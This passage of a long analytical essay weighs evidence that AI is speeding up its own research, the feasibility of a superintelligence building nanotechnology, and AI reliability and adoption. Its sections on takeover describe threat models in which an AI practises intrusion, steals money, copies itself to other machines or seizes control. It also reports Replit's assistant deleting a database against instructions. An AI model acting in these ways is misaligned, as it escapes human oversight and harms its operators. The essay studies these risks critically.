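He now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before, but his view of what follows has changed only moderately. The self-sustaining loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe requires research productivity to rise by about 15 per cent for each point on the index. A single measurement of the overall pace isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic has reached that rate.

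### Google DeepMind and the public record

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and greater investment in the organisation.

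The News International reported on 29 November that the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. He may have been describing a change since October, but his claim could also be true of the earlier period. As ideas get harder to find, steady progress requires more effort, and AI could supply much of that extra effort without speeding progress up. Google DeepMind's steady index is therefore compatible with a large contribution from AI, though it shows that the contribution had not yet accelerated progress there. Kavukcuoglu's interview gave no figures, so it can't establish how large the contribution was.

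Outsiders can use published benchmark scores to test whether AI progress has accelerated. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a straight line, which means steady progress, to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch fitted each curve to data from early AI models, checked how well it predicted the next six months of results, then added another model and repeated the process. This guards against choosing a complicated curve only because it fits past data closely.

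Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also fitted well, so it is unclear from the data whether progress sped up once or keeps accelerating.

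The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration in progress. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

The timing of the public trends weakens them as evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. The change began with the reasoning models of 2024, when coding agents were too weak to help much. A second change may now be starting. In its brief of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on Epoch's index, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score a week later. These scores fit an acceleration, but two models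 are too few to establish a new trend.

### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

Anthropic may have caught up with OpenAI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), responded to METR's assessment by comparing the companies' records separately. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. The leading edge of the industry had therefore not sped up twice. On this account, Anthropic got the same benefit from the same method about a year later, then took the lead because it had already been improving slightly faster than OpenAI.

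This is the most serious alternative to METR's explanation. It fits the date of the change and METR's belief that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. It could also help explain why Google DeepMind saw no acceleration, if DeepMind had already gained what it could from reasoning models. Anthropic's faster pace need not fade under this explanation, since OpenAI's didn't. METR's reason for giving AI most of the credit today is redacted, so outsiders can't weigh it against this alternative.

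The coming year's scores should help distinguish between these two explanations. If reasoning training caused the change, Anthropic's scores should keep rising in roughly a straight line. If AI assistance caused it, the line should get steeper as the assistants improve, and other companies with equally good agents should also see a second acceleration.

A bigger model could also produce a jump that looks like a faster trend. Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its earlier Opus models, and Mowshowitz accepts that public scores alone could show a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace afterwards. That explanation is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included, because they kept improving after the jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) fitted both a jump and a new slope to METR's graph and got a pace 1.63 times the earlier one. Delaying the change of slope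 until ten weeks after the first Mythos model gave 1.69. These are one reader's fits to a few noisy points, but they suggest that a model jump explains some but not all of the 1.9.

METR's confidence about compute applies to the growth of training compute. Experiment compute is harder to rule out as a cause, and Tadepalli has argued that growth in research and development compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. According to You's estimates, the company's total spending on compute has grown at about the same rate, roughly fourfold a year, since 2023. Steady growth would explain fast progress, but not, by itself, why progress sped up. Tadepalli's explanation would work if Anthropic began giving a larger share of its chips to experiments, but Anthropic has not published the long record needed to test this.

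The same reasoning applies to hiring, which one researcher told METR was probably the biggest factor. A workforce growing at its old rate would only continue the old trend. For hiring to have changed the trend, Anthropic must have started hiring faster or hiring better people.

Companies could also have tuned their models to the benchmarks. METR warned that this might have raised its estimate, and that Anthropic's models were nearing the maximum score on many of the tests, where scores are less informative. The WeirdML result lends weight to the warning about tuning, because Epoch AI found acceleration on the kinds of mathematics and programming that developers train for, but none under conditions they had neglected. Still, tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because METR's interviews and internal data supported the same conclusion as the scores.

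### Untidy work

AECI consists of tasks with answers that a program can check, and METR is uncertain how it relates to broader ability. METR's time-horizon tasks are similarly well defined, whereas real projects often start with disagreement about what would count as success.

When METR (2025) gave an AI agent a few of the tasks from its developer trial, the agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed human review. Current agents are much better, but a company that measures only test results could still mistake a growing amount of unusable code for faster research.

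In its November 2026 update of the time-horizon tests, METR added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Models kept improving exponentially on tasks with checkable results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

AI models did much worse when the work required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results,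 but said that researchers need to do much more work before they fully understand the gap.

The failed test designs are more relevant to an intelligence explosion than the philosophy scores, because designing tests is part of AI research. Someone has to decide what a better model would do differently before anyone can train for it. If people at Anthropic still do most of this work, AI could have doubled the company's progress on well-specified tasks by carrying out human ideas faster. That speedup would still depend on how quickly a few thousand people can think of things worth trying.

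## From intelligence to new physical technology

Even if a company got past all these limits and built a superintelligence, the system would need some way to act on the physical world to cause a catastrophe. In some scenarios, it invents one. Ajeya Cotra has argued that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" after a year or two. Molecular nanotechnology means machines that build things by placing individual atoms or molecules.

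Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) separates this forecast into two claims. The first, which Epoch's researchers find quite plausible, is that automated research would quickly produce AI far better than human experts. The second is that enough of these AI systems could build such technologies within a couple of years. The second claim holds only if a shortage of brilliant workers is the main thing delaying those technologies. The researchers complain that people have thought hard about how good AI might become, but almost nobody has worked out how hard any particular technology is to build.

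Forecasts of economic growth don't establish how soon AI could develop nanotechnology. If AI made growth ten times faster, a century of progress might fit into a decade, but nanotechnology might require one century of ordinary progress or five. Other writers point to fruit flies, whose populations can double in days. This proves that physical things can multiply very quickly, but it is a poor guide to how soon a factory could do the same.

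### Estimating how hard a technology is to build

Epoch AI proposes a procedure with three steps:

1. Choose one technology and define it precisely. An example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onwards at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State what the AI can do: how many AI workers there are, how fast they think, how much computing power each one needs and what machines they control.
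3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Repeating the estimate with different assumptions about AI shows which assumptions matter, and it does not require predicting how a superintelligence would think. If a billion AI systems, each as good as the best human experts, could develop nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones surely could too. An estimate that the expert-level systems would fail is less informative, because a smarter system might find another way, but it would show that the forecast depends on abilities beyond those of the best humans.

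The procedure builds on exploratory engineering, which means working out from known physics whether a future machine could work. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used this equation to argue that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel:

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

Here Δ*v* is the speed the rocket gains, *v*<sub>e</sub> is the speed of its exhaust, *m*<sub>0</sub> is its mass with full tanks and *m*<sub>1</sub> is its mass with empty ones. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres a second. Hydrogen burning in oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the full rocket has to weigh about 13 times as much as the empty one, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb. With gunpowder, whose exhaust speed is roughly 1 kilometre a second, it would have to weigh more than 70,000 times as much. Tsiolkovsky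 could therefore choose liquid fuel over gunpowder without building anything, 41 years before the first rocket reached space.

Epoch AI gives two more precedents. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying radio and telephone signals around the world through three satellites that would stay above fixed points on the equator, about 19 years before anyone did it. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg took a 1980s design for a self-copying probe, added a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe.

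Epoch wants to add explicit assumptions about AI, and it knows of only one public example. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build, and found that its capacity could double in weeks. If each doubling took four weeks, capacity would grow about 8,000-fold in a year. But the calculation assumes the robots are already at work, and producing the first few million of them could take far longer than the doublings that follow.

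These successes support the first half of the procedure better than the second. Tsiolkovsky and Clarke were right about what was possible, but they couldn't have worked out from their calculations how long engineers would need to develop pumps, guidance systems and engines that could withstand the heat. Epoch AI concedes that it picked favourable examples. It also concedes that this kind of work is better at finding a plausible route than at predicting how long that route will take, and forecasts of a catastrophe within two years depend on that timing.

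### Drexler's molecular factories

Nanotechnology is a good test because people have already tried to develop it. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in the 1980s and in a 1991 thesis that factories could shrink until their belts, gears and arms handled single molecules. Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid or gas and let them collide at random. In Drexler's scheme, a machine would push a reactive molecule against the exact spot where it should bond, a method called mechanosynthesis. A factory that could make almost anything this way could also make a copy of itself. If each factory took a day to do so, one would become about a million after 20 days, given enough energy and raw material.

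Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, raised two objections in a 2001 magazine article. He argued that a machine would have to hold every atom near a chemical reaction to control it, and that there isn't room for that many arms because the arms are also made of atoms. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His second objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom that bonds to an arm may not come off.

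Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, already join molecules in a precise order without gripping every atom. In a published debate in 2003, Smalley answered that such biological machinery works in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said his factories would use conveyors and computer-controlled positioning devices, not biology. *grey goo is unlikely*, an essay itself sceptical of nanobots, mentions the complaint that Smalley had invented an unworkable approach and then argued against it.

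Cells prove that molecular assembly is possible, but not that it can be done with the hard, dry materials that would let a machine outperform a cell. *grey goo is unlikely* lists physical obstacles to such machines. For example, most 3D printers work by melting material, but a microscopic machine can't keep one part much hotter than the rest. A machine made largely of a rare element would also have trouble copying itself outside a laboratory, just as a lack of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria.

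Eliezer Yudkowsky made Drexler's idea his standard example of how a superintelligence could kill everyone. In his scenario, the AI designs proteins, orders them from a commercial laboratory and uses them to make simple molecular tools. Those tools make better ones, until the AI has self-copying machines made of diamond-like material and no longer needs people. He called this a lower bound, meaning that a real superintelligence would find a plan at least as good. He seems to have coined the term "diamondoid bacteria" for the machines in 2021.

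### What happened in the laboratory

The most detailed criticism comes from titotal (2023), a pseudonymous computational physicist. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* traces what became of the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. The group planned first to place atoms on diamond, then to build complex structures, run many such processes in parallel, and finally make a factory that could copy itself. It hoped to finish the first three steps by 2023 and sell nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, every publication on the group's list was theoretical or computational.

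One of those papers simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool can't grip the atoms, so it has to bond to them, then break that bond once they are in place. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing a brick to your hand, gluing it to the wall and then ripping your hand away. Lowering the pair onto the surface released about 3 electronvolts of energy, so that part was easy. Pulling the tool away took about 5 electronvolts if the atoms stayed behind, and less if they came off with the tool. In the simulations, a tool with a germanium tip failed to leave the atoms behind four times out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time. Two tools that touched each other could also fuse.

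This is very close to Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem, and it appeared in the work of people trying to prove Drexler right. A later paper from the group reported that, with germanium, a more advanced simulation placed the atoms correctly every time. titotal doubted that result, though a reader pointed out that the simpler calculation left out the atoms' vibrations, which could favour correct placement. Only an experiment could settle whether the atoms would be placed reliably.

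Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham led the group's only experimental team. He had first met the project as a critic in a 2004 debate. His team gave up on diamond after ten months. Only one group anywhere had imaged the relevant diamond surface, and without an image nobody can tell whether the atoms have landed in the right place. This made the years of calculation about the best tool useless in practice. The team moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch, which was a real achievement but didn't involve placing any atoms. titotal found little published on diamond mechanosynthesis after 2013.

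Other kinds of nanotechnology have done better. IBM researchers spelled out the company's initials with xenon atoms in 1990, and another team moved chosen silicon atoms by mechanical force alone in 2003. A British team built a molecular arm that uses changes in acidity to pick up a molecule, move it and put it down. Researchers have folded DNA into boxes and flasks, and one team used a DNA device against tumours in mice. Most of these successes rely on chemistry or on materials that life already uses, which fits titotal's guess that any working nanofactory won't be made of diamond.

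titotal guessed that, at the present rate of research, Drexler's kind of nanotechnology is at least 60 years away, if it is possible at all. The present rate is very slow because hardly anyone works on it. The Nanofactory Collaboration had less money than it wanted, and ten months of work by one team is a small test of an idea this ambitious. The record shows that the first step was much harder than its supporters expected. It says little about how far a large, well-funded effort would get.

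### Whether thinking could replace experiments

Fitting 60 years of research into two years would require a 30-fold speed-up. By Amdahl's law, laboratory work that has to happen in sequence and can't go faster could make up no more than a thirtieth of those 60 years. The forecast of a year or two therefore depends on how many experiments a superintelligence could skip, shorten or run side by side.

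titotal expected it to skip few. The equations that govern electrons are too hard to solve exactly for anything but the smallest systems, so physicists use approximations, and even those take much more computing power as the number of atoms grows. A high-quality simulation can occupy a supercomputer for days or weeks. Machine learning speeds up some of the calculations, but the results still need checking against reality. An AI learning Go can play 100,000 games a minute, whereas in a laboratory somebody has to order the parts, prepare the samples, maintain the equipment and work out why the last attempt failed. An AI could build an automated laboratory, but that would be a huge project in itself, and it couldn't use nanotechnology to do it.

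Several readers of titotal's post thought its argument missed the point. Most of the post concerns human research over the next decade or so, and titotal explicitly assumed no intelligence explosion in that time. One reader noted that a simulation lasting weeks is no great obstacle for a patient AI that nobody is watching. Another argued that even AI only as good as a talented PhD student could put almost unlimited labour into theory, and might find approximations that are both fast and accurate. Yudkowsky offers a precedent for such progress. Critics used to object that even a superintelligence might need an impossibly large computer to predict how a protein folds, but in 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made predictions good enough to be useful in most cases.

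AlphaFold, though, had the great advantage of learning from a public archive of more than 100,000 protein structures, which biologists had spent decades measuring. Nobody has a similar archive for placing atoms on diamond, and building one would take the experiments that Moriarty's team couldn't do. A superintelligence might well design a better microscope, but someone would have to build it before the superintelligence could learn anything from it.

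Readers also disagreed about what follows if this plan fails. Some said that titotal had refuted only an illustration, and that a superintelligence could find another route, perhaps through engineered organisms that combine biology with materials no living thing makes. Others answered that Yudkowsky had chosen the example because it seemed the clearest. If the example fails, his prediction could still come true, but it seems to deserve a little less confidence than before. How much less depends on whether the prediction relied on the example, and it rested mainly on how far a superintelligence would surpass people.

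### Proteins designed by a language model

Proteins offer a recent and better test of what reasoning can achieve without experiments. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins using only reasoning and code. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to attach to chosen spots on five human proteins. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), in one case the model first suggested ways the small protein and its target could fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) that would support the fit.

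OpenAI's laboratory partner, Onava, made and tested 322 of the designs. Thirty-five, or 10.9 per cent, showed evidence of attaching to their targets. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the number of successful designs per target ranged from one to 18.

A few years ago, it would have seemed remarkable for a general-purpose language model to get any of these right. Specialised tools still helped, with one assigning amino-acid sequences to GPT-6.2's shapes and two others choosing which candidates to test. RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had a success rate of 19 per cent in its original paper, although the two figures come from separate experiments and are only roughly comparable. The models did better when they started from something known. When they were given an existing structure and asked for a new sequence, 85 per cent of their designs succeeded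 for one target and 62 per cent for another. About two-thirds of the antibody fragments they redesigned also still attached.

OpenAI's models were much weaker at predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best internal model averaged 0.38 and a specialised program averaged 0.93. A superintelligence could use the specialised program, so this weakness wouldn't hold it back much. OpenAI also warns that some of the computer-based scores may partly reflect memorisation, since the test structures were public. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for the laboratory results on new designs.

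An 11 per cent success rate is already very good for a project that needs only one working protein, because testing 30 designs would give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. For a machine with many parts, the value of that rate depends on whether engineers can test the parts separately. Suppose a machine needs ten parts, each with the same 11 per cent success rate. If engineers can test each part alone, they will need about 90 tests on average. If they can test only the finished machine, about one attempt in four billion will work. Diamond mechanosynthesis was stuck for this reason, since the team couldn't see whether a single step had succeeded.

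The tests also measured only whether a protein attached to its target. Faisal notes that OpenAI published no figures on how tightly the proteins bind, how potent they are or whether they are toxic. OpenAI plans to test next whether they do anything useful once attached. Each of those questions needs slower experiments than the last, and a medicine then needs trials in people. Better reasoning should raise the success rate and reduce the number of tests needed, but it can't by itself identify which 35 of the 322 designs worked.

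Biology is also an unusually favourable case. Researchers can order a protein and have it within weeks, cells do the manufacturing, and models can learn from decades of published structures. If laboratory testing is still necessary in biology, it will almost certainly be necessary for materials that nobody has made before. This does not rule out nanotechnology within a few years of superintelligence, but nobody has produced an estimate that supports a date that early.

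### Catastrophe without new technology

A superintelligence might not need to invent anything to do great damage. In 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, asked whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that they concluded AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. It could still do great damage if someone programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

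Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, described the findings in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* and elsewhere. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, he considers extinction possible but extremely difficult to bring about, and he sees pandemics as a greater threat than nuclear war or climate change. He calls for stronger safety measures but doesn't think stopping AI research is the answer.

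People are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet, so the RAND conclusion is believable for the AI of 2025, but it is less reassuring about superintelligence. *The Problem*, by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues including Yudkowsky (2025), argues that AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to systems that also surpass people in science and military skill. It predicts human extinction if researchers build such systems with anything like current methods. An analysis of today's weapons can't refute this prediction, because *The Problem* also predicts that the AI would think of something better. The argument then depends again on how fast the AI could turn an idea into a working device.

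A superintelligence could also take permanent control without killing everyone. It could do that with existing computers, weapons, money and people, so estimates of how long nanotechnology will take have little bearing on this possibility.

### Skills learned in a data centre

Paul Christiano thinks this could happen very soon. He helped invent the standard method for training chatbots on human preferences, heads the safety research organisation Alignment Research Center, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In an interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one in three chance that, if developers don't slow down, superintelligence will exist within a year and be powerful enough to overthrow the government. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if companies go ahead at full speed. If a takeover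 would require superintelligence, that last figure, combined with the one in three chance, implies a more than 30 per cent chance of takeover once superintelligence arrives.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that Christiano could have described much the same dangers a decade ago, apart from the timing. Christiano's main evidence for the new date is the growing automation of AI research.

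Christiano disagrees that an AI trained on mathematics and code would be helpless in politics or war. He argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. He also expects a superintelligence to learn well from real experience, so it could quickly make up for gaps in its training.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* takes the opposite view, arguing that nobody gets good at most things without practice and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise. A model that learns more from each example wouldn't solve this, because for most skills the relevant examples don't exist. On this view, AI could become generally superintelligent only through slow, expensive use in the real world, which would give people time to react.

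Robotics provides some evidence for both sides. Robots can practice quickly and cheaply in simulation, but the skills they learn there can fail on a real machine, a problem engineers call the sim-to-real gap. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, describes how the robotics company Figure taught a robot to walk by simulating years of practice in a few hours. The real robot then walked without any adjustment. But the method works less well for many other tasks. Lee thinks a similar gap explains why AI has transformed programming and mathematics but changed the work of lawyers, architects and salespeople much less. He doesn't expect massive disruption to reach other professions in 2027 or 2028.

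The gap is likely to be narrowest in computer security. A copy of a program in a data centre behaves almost exactly like the same program in a bank, so an AI can practise breaking into the copy repeatedly and find out at once whether it has succeeded. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest for what an AI could do through computers, including stealing money or copying itself to other machines. Persuading officials, running a secret organisation or commanding soldiers would be harder to practise, because real people react differently from simulated ones and a failed attempt could reveal the plan. Yet human leaders have seized power without practising it first, relying on general skills and a good knowledge of other people, and a language model has been trained on more writing about both than any of those leaders read.

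Physical limits would still matter after an AI takeover. Chips fail, and replacing them takes power stations, mines and fabs that millions of people now run. Until robots could do that work, an AI that wanted to keep operating would need most of those people alive and working. This dependence makes rapid extinction less likely than rapid loss of control, unless the AI didn't care about its own survival or made a mistake.

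## Reliability and adoption in the wider world

An AI that needs people to run its factories and power stations also needs them to trust it with important work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argue that this trust will grow slowly however fast the technology improves. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. They think people can stay in control of AI throughout, without any scientific breakthrough.

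### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new methods from innovation, which turns methods into products, and from diffusion, the spread of those products through society. They think something different limits the speed of each stage. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a World Bank talk named after the essay, split diffusion in two and gave an example and a measure for each stage:

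| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same few ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | Able models still make unreliable products |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and some uses are unsafe |
| Adaptation | Products tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Companies, laws and customs have to change |

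Electricity is their main precedent for the last stage. Factory owners gained little at first from installing electric power. The large gains came about 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, once owners had rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Self-driving cars show how the danger of failure limits innovation. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours because losing a practice game harms no one. Cars also improve with practice, but a crash can kill someone, so developers could expand driving on real roads only gradually, and the process took more than two decades.

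Narayanan and Kapoor expect high-stakes uses to spread slowest. They had earlier examined about 50 kinds of software that make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used decades-old statistical methods. Complex models are harder to test for every situation that might arise, and regulators often require such tests.

Some readers took the essay to mean that AI would soon stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor corrected this in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They expect AI's effects to come slowly even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and they don't think the effects will be small or predictable. They wrote that AI improving itself would not change their conclusion, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI system, but they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be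 wrong if self-improvement succeeded.

By July 2026 that concession had become part of the main argument. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI improving itself. An intelligence explosion would be such a discontinuity, so the framework can't be used as evidence against one. It can still help predict what happens outside the AI companies before an explosion, and perhaps for some time afterwards.

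### How small errors add up

Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what AI can do and what it does dependably the capability-reliability gap. It matters most in long tasks. If each of *n* steps has a probability ε of going wrong, the errors are independent, and any error spoils the result, the chance of success is

$$P = (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

The table gives the chance that a hypothetical AI managing a hospital patient's care would make no mistakes in choosing tests, setting doses and deciding when to send the patient home.

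| Error rate per decision | 10 decisions | 100 decisions | 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An AI that is right 99 per cent of the time would therefore make at least one mistake with most patients who need 100 decisions. The formula overstates the risk in a real hospital, where staff catch many errors and patients recover from others. If a pharmacist caught nine in ten of the mistakes, the chance of an error-free stay would rise from 37 to 90 per cent. A second copy of the same AI might catch far fewer, because it would tend to make the same mistakes.

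Similar arithmetic applies to METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. If an AI is equally likely to fail in every minute of work, the tasks it completes 99 per cent of the time are about 69 times shorter. An AI with a 16-hour horizon would therefore complete only 14-minute tasks that reliably. But after six more doublings of the horizon, which would take a year and a half at the recent pace, it would complete tasks of almost 16 hours with 99 per cent reliability. On this simple model, unreliability delays the use of AI for a given task by a year or two.

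That delay would be longer if reliability improved more slowly than ability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) found that it had. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests included 165 general tasks, such as finding information online, and 26 simulated customer service requests to an airline. Each model tried every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made some of the software tools fail, and asked the models how confident they were.

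Overall reliability improved only slightly in 24 months, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Newer models predicted their own success more accurately and broke fewer rules. They handled tool failures well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Models often failed at tasks they had completed on another attempt.

The overall score is a poor guide to how dependable an agent is for a customer, because Rabanser and colleagues designed it to be independent of ability. On their measure of consistent outcomes, an agent that fails a task every time scores a perfect 1, but its score would drop to 0.36 if it improved enough to succeed four times in five. The results are good evidence that models remain inconsistent, but weaker evidence that they aren't becoming more dependable in the everyday sense. The study covered models from OpenAI, Google and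 Anthropic, which have since released more capable ones.

Averages can hide the errors that matter most. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most failures by AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic, and recommends testing whether a system can recover from its mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a working database despite instructions not to. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, and a test with a few hundred tasks could not establish an error rate that low.

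### AI in medicine

The software company Epic sold hospitals a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its accuracy in testing could have come partly from doctors having spotted the problem first.

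Much more capable systems now exist. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that tested its system MAI-DxO and general physicians on simulated cases, which they worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the physicians, who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

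This result weakens any argument that AI must be nearly perfect before doctors rely on it. Doctors also make mistakes, and in these cases the software made far fewer. But real patients forget symptoms, describe them badly or have several illnesses at once, and the percentage of correct diagnoses doesn't show how much harm the wrong ones would do. Only trials in clinics can establish whether the software would still do better than doctors.

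A state-approved pilot of a much simpler use began with real patients in Utah in October 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) reports that an AI from the company Nolla Health may prescribe from a short list of topical acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample.

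Starting with a minor condition and loosening oversight in stages is just what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the stages depend on the number of patients, and a busy online service could see 500 people in a few weeks. That is also a small sample for detecting rare harms. If none of the 500 patients was seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, or 600 in every 100,000 patients, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The risk is probably acceptable for acne creams, which rarely do serious damage, but a drug that can cause fatal bleeding would need a much larger trial.

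Even very good medical AI may not replace doctors quickly. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Narayanan noted in his World Bank talk that forecasters still expected the profession to grow for decades, though apparently not because radiologists were better than AI at any particular skill. Doctors also use AI more cautiously than the headlines suggest. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most said they used it, but that included transcribing notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

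Drug development has a different obstacle, because AI can suggest drugs much faster than researchers can test them in people. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for improving clinical trials, perhaps by doing more of the testing on computers. Their proposals would therefore remove some of the limits that make their forecast slow.

### A billion users

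More than a billion people now use AI, four years after the release of ChatGPT. That seems hard to reconcile with decades of slow diffusion.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access is different from use. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In their 2025 guide, they add that almost a year after ChatGPT's users got reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent used them on any given day. They also dismiss a popular chart showing ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, because many of those users were just curious.

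Those figures are old, and curiosity can't explain what has happened since. Anthropic's revenue grew about fivefold in the first five months of 2026, and businesses don't keep paying for tools they rarely use. At Google DeepMind, AI writes most of the production code. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have underestimated how fast AI could spread in work where people can check the results and undo mistakes.

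Unreliability is a stronger reason to expect slow adoption where nobody checks the AI's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person. AI can therefore reach a billion people as an assistant while humans keep making high-stakes decisions for much longer.

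The wider economy had also changed little by the spring. The journalist Derek Thompson, a critic of the framework's treatment of risk, discussed it in May (Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that he agreed with them about jobs. American economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that seemed vulnerable to automation.

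Narayanan expects AI to take over a great deal of work eventually. In a July interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), he said that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely enough. He thinks humans will keep the work that nobody has specified, including deciding what to do next, because they won't want AI handling unforeseen problems. This prediction depends partly on what people choose, and they may choose differently if AI gets better at such work.

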